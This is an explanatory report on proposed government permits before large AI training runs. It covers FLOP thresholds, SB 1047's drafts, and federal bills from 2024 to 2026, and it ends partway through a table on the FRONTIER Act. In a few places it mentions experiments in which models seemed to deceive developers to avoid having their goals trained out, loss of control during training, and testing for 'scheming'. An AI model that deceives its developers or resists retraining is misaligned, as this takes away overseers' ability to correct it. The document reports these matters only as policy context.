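# Government permits before large AI training runs, and how they would affect the pace of AI development

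## What a training permit is

A training permit is government approval that a developer must have before it can lawfully start a large AI training run. Several bills and proposals would require one for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. This would go well beyond most existing rules for such models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules and commitments, six of them US state bills. It lists four duties common to all nine: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and reduce them. A developer can do all of these without seeking permission to train. Under a permit law, it would have to apply and wait for a decision, so the pace of AI development would depend partly on how long those decisions take.

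### The stages of a training run

A large AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the model does its tasks well. The developer first prepares a cluster (many thousands of chips wired together in a data centre), gathers data and tries out methods in small experimental runs. In the next stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, over trillions of tokens, and software adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks such as programming problems and software strengthens whatever led to success. Finally, the developer tests the model, sometimes with outside evaluators, and releases it.

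In practice these stages overlap. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test them while training continues. Staff can use a model inside the company long before customers can. The split of computation between the stages has also changed. When governments first wrote size limits into rules, the standard view was that pretraining used about 99% of the computation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cited industry estimates of 10 to 20% for everything after pretraining, a share that many observers expected to grow.

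The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the start of the large pretraining run as the beginning of a model's life, and treat anything the same developer does to the model afterwards as work on the same model. A permit requirement would most naturally apply at the start of that run, though a legislature might also want to cover a large reinforcement-learning run on an older model.

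### FLOP, chips, months and dollars

Laws usually measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that its computers perform. People can easily confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Both CSIS and Ball and Ramakrishnan make this mistake when they define the term.

FLOP is an attractive measure because one number captures both the size of the model and the amount of data. The European Commission explains that training computation is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. For language models, the usual approximation is six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

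A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it starts, which is important for any rule that applies before training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction error falls reliably as computation and data increase, so a developer can roughly forecast performance from the inputs. This is why rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) used 10^26. Neither threshold marks a level at which models are known to become dangerous, and it is hard to choose a good one.

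What does 10^26 FLOP mean in practice? The same order had a separate threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second at theoretical peak. A cluster of exactly that speed would need

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

if every chip ran flat out the whole time, which never happens. Assume instead that each chip peaks at 10^15 operations per second, achieves 40% of that in real training, and rents for $2 an hour. (These are round numbers for illustration, of about the right order for the hardware of 2023.) The cluster then holds 100,000 chips and takes 29 days. A developer with 25,000 chips needs 116 days, a little under four months. Either way the run uses about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, before salaries, failed attempts and experiments. Lawmakers seem to have done similar sums: California's vetoed bill SB 1047 ended up pairing 10^26 FLOP with a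 minimum computing cost of $100 million. Chips get faster and cheaper, so the dollar figure for a fixed number of FLOP falls over time.

### Three conditions

A rule creates a training permit if it meets three conditions.

1. Prohibition: starting the run without permission is unlawful.
2. Public decision: a public authority, or a body exercising that authority's power on its behalf, grants or refuses the permission.
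3. Timing: the decision comes before training starts.

Several other devices look similar, and press reports often call all of them "licensing" or "approval".

| Device | Is an unapproved start unlawful? | Who decides? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training permit | Yes | Public authority | Before the run |
| Notification duty | No | Nobody; the authority only receives information | No decision |
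| Self-certification | No; the developer needs only its own statement | The developer | Before the run, as a rule |
| Deployment approval | No; only an unapproved release is | Public authority | After training |
| General licence for the developer | Yes, for a firm with no licence | Public authority | Once, before many runs |
| Power to halt a run | No | Public authority | After the start |

A general licence is hard to distinguish from a training permit. If a law forbids unlicensed firms to train large models, the licence literally meets all three conditions. But a licensing body judges the firm once, and the firm then starts runs as it likes, whereas a permit body judges each run. "Permission" in the definition therefore has to mean permission for a particular run. This matters for pace because a licensed firm waits only once, rather than before every run. It is not always clear which of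 the two a proposal would require. Avin's *AI Regulation* sets out a flowchart for regulating advanced models in which one box concerns permission for "a high risk model" and another concerns whether the developer has permission to train such models in general.

After Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible executive order requiring deployment approval, under which models with serious security implications would reach the public only once proven safe, as CSIS recounts. President Trump signed a much milder order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, lets developers volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under a separate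 clause, the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for either the development or the release of models. Developers may lawfully decline to give access, though a firm that wants the government's goodwill might find that hard.

A training run that requires a permit can't start until the authority approves it, whereas a power to halt lets a run proceed unless the authority intervenes. The US government used a somewhat similar power in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That measure applied to a finished model and did not restrict training.

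### Four cases

The closest thing to a training permit in EU law is a notice. The AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or after it becomes known that it will. Developers allocate computing power before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total and send the notice at that stage, giving the figure in FLOP and explaining how they calculated it. The notice requirement does not prohibit training. The developer may start the day after sending the notice, and a notice sent near the end of the two weeks could arrive after training has begun. If the developer argues that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, the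 Commission decides only how to classify the model, and the developer's obligations continue while it considers the argument. The timing condition does not apply because no official decides whether the developer may train.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, came a little closer to a permit on timing. It required companies to report "ongoing or planned activities" in training models above 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data), along with their protections against theft and the results of safety tests. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then proposed a detailed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), companies would have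 reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and the Bureau would have replied with questions. Officials could therefore have known of a run six months ahead, but the order gave them no power to refuse it. It lacked both the prohibition and the public decision that a permit involves.

Now suppose that a law forbids any large run without approval but treats an application as granted after 30 days of silence. This is a permit. A developer that starts on day ten breaks the law, and by the time it may start, the outcome is settled. The public decision is the doubtful part, since on day 31 no official need have read the application. It holds because the authority could have refused and the legislature fixed in advance what silence would mean. Take away the power to refuse and the scheme is a notification duty with a waiting period. (The 30 days in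 Executive Order 14409 are something else again: a window for voluntary access, with no approval at the end of it.)

The last case is a state-licensed private auditor that issues the permits. This arrangement meets the prohibition and timing conditions if the statute makes it unlawful to start a run without the auditor's certificate. If the state also sets the standard, can withdraw the auditor's licence and gives legal force to its refusals, the auditor is exercising public power and the certificate is a permit. Avin allows for something like this, with approval from "a recognised peer review process" as an alternative to a regulator's licence. A duty to undergo third-party evaluation is weaker, because it does not by itself let the evaluator forbid a run. CSIS reports that Illinois has imposed such a duty in its bill SB 315.

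### Before training or before release

The usual reasons for a government to decide before training, when there is no model to examine, are the risks of theft, internal use and loss of control. Some of these reasons support a permit better than others.

Theft is the simplest example of a harm that a review before release may come too late to prevent. A model's weights are a file, and a thief who copies a capable checkpoint has the model whatever a regulator later decides about its release. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some of the most valuable targets exist before the model does, such as a new training method that a rival state could steal or safety-critical systems that an insider could sabotage. An authority that inspects a firm's security before the run can require repairs while they still help. But a standing security rule for every large developer could achieve much of this without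 decisions on individual runs. That is closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, since they want to regulate firms rather than models.

Deployment approval does not cover a model's use inside the company that developed it. A developer could use a model it never releases to trade on financial markets, monitor its own security systems or help build the next model. If the model does not behave as its developer intends, it could pass the fault on to whatever it builds or monitors. This risk is a good reason to require a check before the model is first used internally, but a weaker reason to require one before training, because the model could be tested after training and before that first use.

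The risk of losing control of a model during training is the argument that most requires an early decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous traits, if they arise, are likely to arise during training. They point to preliminary experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained out of them, though in 2025 researchers still disputed how far these results applied to ordinary conditions. A test at the end of training comes too late if a model can do harm during reinforcement learning, when it may already be running code and using other software.

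The same paper also gives the best reason to wait. It argues that a model's capabilities are hardest to establish during training, and that some may be indeterminate until training is over, or even after that. Before the run, an official has even less to go on, only a plan, a security arrangement and a forecast. The forecast is decent for average prediction error but much worse for particular skills. Caputo notes that models sometimes show abilities that nobody predicted from their training objectives. Some of what a model can do also depends on how people run it later. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better on many tasks when it has more time to work on a question, and the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. An official who approved or refused runs by size alone would have misjudged both models.

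Officials can test a finished model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, has agreements with five developers to do this before release, according to CSIS. Waiting until training is finished also avoids delaying harmless runs, and there may be many of those above any fixed threshold. But by the time of the test, the developer has already spent the money and the weights exist.

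Some proposals split the permit decision into stages. In Avin's flowchart, the developer seeks permission, trains a small version of the model, submits it to outside evaluation, and then scales up in steps, with new evaluations of checkpoints along the way. Development stops if the model shows unexpected risky behaviour at any step. This puts much less weight on the first decision, since evidence accumulates as the model grows. However, it depends on the danger being visible at one of the checkpoints. Avin says the scheme does not address some threats, including a model that begins to deceive its developers between steps without earlier warning.

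## SB 1047 and duties before training without official sign-off

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to do substantial work before a large training run, but none of its main versions required official approval for the run. Many people nevertheless mistook it for a licensing law. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

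### What the final text required

Both houses passed the final, enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and sent it to the governor. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP if the developer estimated that this computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training started. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on additional data, if this took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the FLOP thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation.

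The dollar condition could have excluded large runs from the bill over time. If the price of a chip-hour fell from $2 to below about $1.44, the previous section's $140 million example run would cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer apply to it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, describes this problem and concludes that only new legislation could fix it.

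The bill listed what a developer had to do "before beginning to initially train" a covered model:

- Protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, with security that matched the risks, including the risk from sophisticated and well-resourced attackers.
- Build the capability for a "full shutdown", which meant promptly stopping the training run, the model and every derivative of it that the developer controlled. Copies in other people's hands did not count.
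- Adopt a written safety and security protocol. It had to describe the developer's safeguards, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for a third party to check whether the developer was complying.
- Put senior staff in charge of making sure that employees and contractors followed the protocol.
- Publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send the same copy to the state's Attorney General, who could ask for the full version.

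The same list included an annual review of the protocol and a duty to keep it on file for five years after the model's withdrawal. The drafting was somewhat loose here, since a developer can't finish either of those before training begins. But the list contained no waiting period, so a developer that had done the work could send its protocol to the Attorney General and start training the same day.

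The protocol was meant to prevent "critical harm". One main example was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The others were mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but a developer's fine depended mostly on harm. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For the $140 million run, those limits are $14 million and $42 million. Operators of large clusters had to check their customers' identities, and faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first failure and $100,000 for a later one, with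 a $10 million cap for related violations. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, and the text did not require harm for one, so a judge could perhaps have halted a run that a developer had started without a protocol.

### How the bill changed

The California Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, so an accurate description of the April version can be badly wrong about the August version.

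| Version | What the developer had to show before training | Who received the documents | Could the recipient refuse the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Whether it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability; if it could not, safeguards and no unreasonable risk | Frontier Model Division | No |
| 16 April | The same safeguards, unless the developer chose to claim an exemption by meeting the "reasonably exclude" test | Frontier Model Division | No |
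| June committee amendments | A protocol giving "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Frontier Model Division, under a new board | No |
| Enrolled text, August | A protocol that would meet the developer's duty of "reasonable care" | Attorney General | No |

The February draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), set the hardest test. Before training, a developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This required it to reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, even after other people had modified it. A developer could also make the determination if the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a plainly harmless model, or than one that already had a determination. A developer that made the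 determination had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology, and was then exempt from most of the other duties.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train if it had security, a shutdown capability and a protocol much like those in the final text, followed the Division's guidance, and sent the Division a copy of the protocol. It also had to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This was the closest SB 1047 came to forbidding particular runs, but the developer itself decided whether the clause applied.

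The California Legislature then softened the test in steps. Its text of 8 April kept the determination compulsory but excused honest mistakes, provided that the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing the run and stopped operating the model until it complied. Eight days later the Legislature changed "shall determine" to "may determine" and renamed the result a "limited duty exemption", which made the determination an optional way to avoid other obligations. By early June the developer needed only "reasonable assurance" that the model was not hazardous, and the bill defined this as less than full or practical certainty.

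The June amendments abolished the exemption. They also loosened the bill's rules on starting training, by deleting the clause about refraining from it, and tightened a parallel clause about release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had worried that "refrain" was too weak, since it arguably asked a developer only to try not to release a dangerous model, so it replaced the word with a flat prohibition on release.

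Those amendments would also have required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited private auditor before they used or released a covered model. This was the closest the bill came to requiring official permission, but it applied only to finished models, so it amounted to a deployment approval. The enrolled text replaced the certificate with an annual audit that was not a condition of training or release.

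By the end of August, the bill had dropped the Frontier Model Division and would have sent the documents to the Attorney General. It kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but the board's job was to approve regulations and guidance. The final standard was reasonable care. Excluding a hazardous capability requires a developer to know something about a model that does not exist yet, whereas reasonable care concerns the developer's own conduct, which an outsider can start to judge from its security and protocol. The bill listed several relevant considerations, including whether the developer had followed its protocol and how that protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company that was no worse than its competitors would therefore have had a decent defence, though a less reliable one if the whole industry's precautions were poor.

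None of these versions created a training permit, because none made training wait for an official decision. The Frontier Model Division could review certificates, issue guidance, accredit auditors and advise the Attorney General, but it could not approve or refuse a training run. The February draft is best described as self-certification, with a second route for developers that could not certify. The enrolled text made it unlawful to start training without the required preparations, but let the developer decide when those were complete.

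### Why critics thought it blocked training

Critics nevertheless treated the bill as a rule that stops people in advance instead of punishing them for harm afterwards. In a passage quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a developer can't tell whether a model is hazardous without testing it, and can't test it without training it, yet the bill required developers to determine this before training. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether.

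The Chamber was wrong about the effect of the bill as it then stood. The exemption had been optional since April, and a developer that didn't claim it could train under the ordinary duties. Even in February, failing to make the determination led to more safeguards but did not in itself stop the run. The Chamber was right, though, that it made little sense to certify a model's capabilities before building it. The committee also found this confusing, and gave that as one of its reasons for removing the exemption.

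A better version of the objection, consistent with the bill's text, is that a cautious legal department could have held up a run for weeks over either of two legal risks, without any official asking it to. Until June, a developer that went ahead and later discovered a hazardous capability might have had to persuade a court that the risk had looked reasonable when it started. An executive who certified an exemption also did so under penalty of perjury. It is hard to say how often such delays would have happened, and the June and August amendments removed much of the reason for them.

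The bill's defenders replied that it did "not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI" and did not ban models above a given size. According to the same committee analysis, the duties applied only to runs costing more than $100 million, and the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures the developers already claimed to follow. The bill's text supports the defenders on licensing. It is more debatable whether the duties were light, since security against sophisticated attackers can be expensive and companies that claim to have it may not.

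### A developer ready to train on 1 March

Suppose Newsom had signed the bill. A developer has rented a cluster of 25,000 chips that will be ready on 1 March 2026, and it plans a training run of slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, costing about $140 million. The dates in this example are invented, but the deadlines come from the bill's enrolled text.

| Date | Step | Could it cost time? |
|---|---|---|
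| January and February | The developer improves its security, builds the shutdown capability and writes its protocol | Yes, if the work is unfinished on 1 March |
| February | The cluster's operator checks the developer's identity, means of payment and purpose | Perhaps a few days |
| 28 February | The developer publishes the redacted protocol and sends it to the Attorney General | No, because it needs no reply |
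| 1 March | Training starts | |
| 10 April | The developer discovers that an intruder has reached the model's weights | It must report this by 13 April, but the report does not stop the run |
| 25 June | Training ends and the developer assesses the model for critical harm | Yes, if the assessment takes longer than the developer's usual tests |
| 16 July | The developer releases the model | Yes, if an unreasonable risk remains, because release is then unlawful |
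| 15 August | Last day to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance | No |

Before training, almost all of the possible delay comes from the developer's own preparation. If its security needs another six weeks of work when the chips are ready, the run starts on 12 April. At $2 per chip-hour, the idle cluster costs $1.2 million a day, or about $50 million over the six weeks, so the company has a strong incentive to start the security work during the cluster's construction. A second run would need less preparation, because the protections and the protocol would already exist. If the developer materially changed the protocol, it would have 30 days to publish the new version.

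A slow Attorney General's office could not have delayed the start of the training run. An Attorney General who thought the protocol inadequate would have had to go to court, and the run could have continued unless a judge ordered otherwise.

The bill could have caused more delay after training. From 25 June until it finished its assessment, the developer could use the model only for training, evaluation or legal compliance. It could not, for example, use the model to write code for its other products. This restriction was broader than an ordinary deployment rule because it covered internal use as well as release.

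### What later state laws kept

In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that SB 1047 did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It still required developers to write and publish a protocol, but no longer required them to have one before training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the July 2025 version as a "light-touch approach" based on transparency. Developers had to describe their cybersecurity practices, but the bill set no standard for them. Under the committee's amendments, developers had to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but were not required to have that ability. They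 had to publish a report on each new model by the time they deployed it, and had 15 days to report a serious incident, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047.

The July version of SB 53 also defined a "large developer" as one that had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company planning its first run of that size therefore had no duties under the bill until the run began. In this respect, SB 53 was less like a training permit than SB 1047.

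New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also required a written protocol, but before deployment rather than before training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. According to CSIS, Illinois's SB 315 adds third-party evaluation, which resembles SB 1047's annual audit more than its pre-training requirements. The duties shared by the regimes CSIS compared, such as publishing a safety framework, are roughly those of SB 1047's protocol without the requirement to have it in place before training.

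## Bills and proposals that would require permission

Two advocacy groups have proposed laws that would require developers to get permission before training a large model, and a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would probably do the same. Most of the other federal bills from 2024 to 2026 would let developers start a run without permission, as SB 1047 would have, though some would let officials hold up the release of the finished model.

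### Permits in two advocacy groups' proposals

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy organisation, wrote an early American permit bill as model legislation, a ready-made bill that an outside group offers to legislators. Its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) outlines the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. A new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would run a permit system for advanced AI that classifies systems by risk. The agency would also monitor AI hardware and hold emergency powers against imminent threats. People who broke the rules would face civil and criminal liability, and the act would protect whistleblowers.

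These parts depend on each other. Risk levels allow a permit law to exempt ordinary software. Hardware monitoring helps enforce the law, since an agency can't stop an unlawful run it doesn't know about, and a company can hide a training plan much more easily than 100,000 chips. Emergency powers deal with dangers that appear after the agency has granted a permit. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, defended the package by arguing that private companies "lack the right incentives" to address the risk fully, so the government must be ready to step in quickly.

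The Center for AI Policy's draft *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) grew out of wider consultations. The center matched the draft to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that had approached more than 45 government offices, non-profits and AI developers.

A year later, the Center for AI Policy published a successor, the *Responsible AI Act (RAIA)* (2025), which kept the hardware monitoring, the liability rules, the government office and the emergency powers, but based its permits on "independent private audits". This could shorten the wait for a decision if the office has to issue a permit whenever a qualified auditor is satisfied, because the auditor would effectively decide. If the office can still refuse, the wait could be longer, because the developer would need approval from both the auditor and the office.

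The 2025 permits less clearly apply to training. The group introduced both versions as laws requiring that AI "be developed safely", which suggests that permits would apply before release. But auditors, like officials, have little to examine before a training run, so an audit-based permit is easier to apply to a finished model.

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, proposes separate licences for training, computing and applications. The training licence is the closest to a training permit. The computing licence would apply to whoever operates the chips, which may be a cloud company with no model of its own, and the application licence to whoever puts a model to a new use. Three different applicants could therefore each need a licence for the same project. The advantage is that a regulator could catch a training run through the data centre even if the developer never applied for a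 licence.

### The Romney bill: a power to prohibit release

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have let the U.S. Commerce Department prohibit the release of a model. It would also have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under a new Under Secretary of Commerce. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the bill in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended and the bill lapsed.

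The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if they were general-purpose or designed for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The definition also required a model to be "accessible to users in the United States", which was careless drafting, because the office was supposed to review models before outside users could reach them.

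A company became a covered developer as soon as it took steps to start a training run. It then had to follow federal standards for cybersecurity and for adversarial testing and other precautions during training, and report how it complied. It did not need the office's permission to train. Owners of very large data centres had to report where the centres were.

Before release, the developer had to test the model with an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results with a written notice. The Under Secretary could then choose whether to open a review. Reviewers would mainly assess whether the developer had done enough to stop the model from producing outputs that pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. They would compare the model with what a person could do without any covered frontier model, so a new model could fail even if it was no more dangerous than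 a competitor's model already on the market.

The office could require these evaluations to test only for the listed harms. This excluded loss of control unless it led to one of those harms, even though loss of control is the strongest reason for deciding before training.

How long could all this take? The first review had to finish within 90 days after the office accepted the notice, and the office had five more days to announce the result. If the Under Secretary prohibited release, the developer was entitled to an explanation and could ask for a second review, which had priority and another 90-day limit. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A developer that lost both reviews, and filed each request on the day it received the bad news, could wait

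90 + 5 + 90 + 5 + 90 = 280 days,

or a little over nine months. Any time that it spent improving the model's safeguards between reviews would come on top, as would any delay before the office accepted the notice.

However, S. 5616 expressly forbade releasing a model only once the Under Secretary had prohibited it, not while the review was under way. A developer could perhaps have released its model the day after sending in its notice. If it had published the weights for anyone to download, a prohibition on day 90 would have come too late, because nobody can recall the copies. The Secretary might have closed this gap with regulations on timelines, which another clause allowed.

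Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model risked up to ten years in prison. Other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a federal court for further remedies. The bill authorised $50 million for the office instead of charging developers for reviews.

The effect on the pace of development would have depended heavily on the definition of "deploy", which meant giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could have kept using a blocked model internally for the whole 280 days, including to help build its next model. It would have lost sales and perhaps some of the money for its next run, but it would not have had to postpone that run.

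### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill: compulsory testing with no pass mark

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would also restrict release. It would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and bar them from releasing a system unless they do. According to Congress Docket, a bill tracker, "advanced" means trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Secretary of Energy could change this threshold only with Congress's approval. Developers would have to give the Secretary their code, training data, weights and details of the training on request.

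The tests cover more than those in S. 5616. The department would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks and develop recommendations for containing them.

The bill requires developers to take part in the programme before releasing a system, but it doesn't set a standard the system must meet. A developer that cooperates fully may therefore release a system even after receiving an alarming report. The officials who run the programme have no express power to refuse, although a company might delay release out of embarrassment over the evidence they collect, or Congress might act on it.

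Whether the programme would delay releases depends on what "participate" means. If enrolling and answering requests is enough, a developer could release a model almost at once. If the developer must complete the tests, release depends on how fast the department works, and the bill sets no time limit for testing and no procedure for appeal. The bill also gives the department 90 days to set up the programme but does not delay the ban on release to match, so on a strict reading no developer could comply during that period.

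A company must participate once it takes steps to start a training run. The department could therefore ask for information about a run in progress, but the company would not need an answer from the department before starting.

A company that breaks the rules in S. 2938 would have to pay at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum daily penalty in S. 5616. A year of violations would cost at least $365 million, more than twice the cost of the $140 million example run.

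The bill could also lead to a real permit system later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, with recommendations on licensing and on continuous monitoring of AI hardware. The programme would also prepare options, up to nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely. But the Secretary could only recommend these measures, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

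### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now H.R. 10538, goes much further than either Senate bill because it would restrict development itself. It would ban some systems permanently, pause work on others until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules, and then require official review of advanced models.

The sponsors' materials define the banned systems in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release that came with the bill, reprinted as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains.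 The difference is considerable because one could argue that existing models already match people across a broad range of tasks, but it is much harder to argue that they exceed people across most domains. Both versions also ban any system capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its general level of ability.

A separate ban covers what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Casar added the capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. A developer often can't know before training whether a model will have these characteristics, so it might start a run lawfully and end up with a model it isn't allowed to keep. The ban on deception could also apply to some existing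 models, depending on how strictly the department reads it.

The pause would apply to advanced AI development, though Casar said it would not stop all AI systems. It would last until the department was operating and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. No end date appears in the published accounts. S. 5616, by comparison, gave its office 180 days to open and the Under Secretary a year to issue regulations. If the new department also took a year, developers could not lawfully start a covered run during that year, however good their precautions. A cabinet department might well take longer, since it would have to recruit specialists and set up a scientific advisory board while writing the rules.

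Press accounts differ on what happens after the pause. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes a requirement for federal approval before an advanced system can be deployed. In the Futurism article *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) describes a permitting process that would give AI companies credentials to work on advanced AI. These credentials could amount to a training permit.

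Other reports suggest that the bill contains both. Roll Call describes a requirement to submit "pre-development plans" to the department and then obtain final approval before public deployment. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, states more explicitly that companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and that those models would need approval before deployment. The Associated Press and Wilkins may therefore have described two stages of the same process.

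This makes a requirement for permission before development likely, but it doesn't quite establish that each training run would need a separate decision. None of these accounts quotes the clause that would create the requirement. The credentials Wilkins describes sound like a general licence for the company, while the authorisation for qualifying models that Tom's Guide describes sounds more like a decision on each model. Submitting the plans Roll Call describes would only be notification unless the developer also had to wait for an answer.

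The distinction affects how much a wait would cost. Suppose the department took 90 days over each decision, the limit in S. 5616, and the developer with 25,000 rented chips could not use them for anything else in the meantime. If every run needed its own permit, the idle chips, at $1.2 million a day, would add $108 million to the $140 million cost of each run. With a general licence, the developer would pay the extra $108 million only once, and if it needed approval only for deployment, it could train immediately and wait after the model was finished.

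The department's secretary would have wide discretion over who has to apply. According to Wilkins, the secretary would define "advanced" AI and could adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Adjusting it would help the department keep up as more efficient training lets smaller runs produce equally capable models. But a developer planning a run for next year could not be sure today's threshold would still apply. Developers would also have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The published accounts mention no deadline for the department's decisions, no fee and no right of appeal.

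The penalties include up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that this maximum would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside companies, who violate the law recklessly. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would have less to prove than under S. 5616, which required a person to act knowingly. Wilkins adds that individual employees could be banned from working in the industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and forfeit assets and intellectual property. The department could also order a developer to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

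### Drafts that rely on intervention

Several proposals from 2026 would give the government a larger role without requiring developers to get permission before training. Officials who wanted to stop a run would have to take the initiative and find the evidence to justify it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July draft by Representative Jay Obernolte, is built around the developer's own safety framework and outside checks on it. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The duties depend on the developer's finances over the previous three years:

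| Category | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, with assessments by a government-licensed verification organisation |

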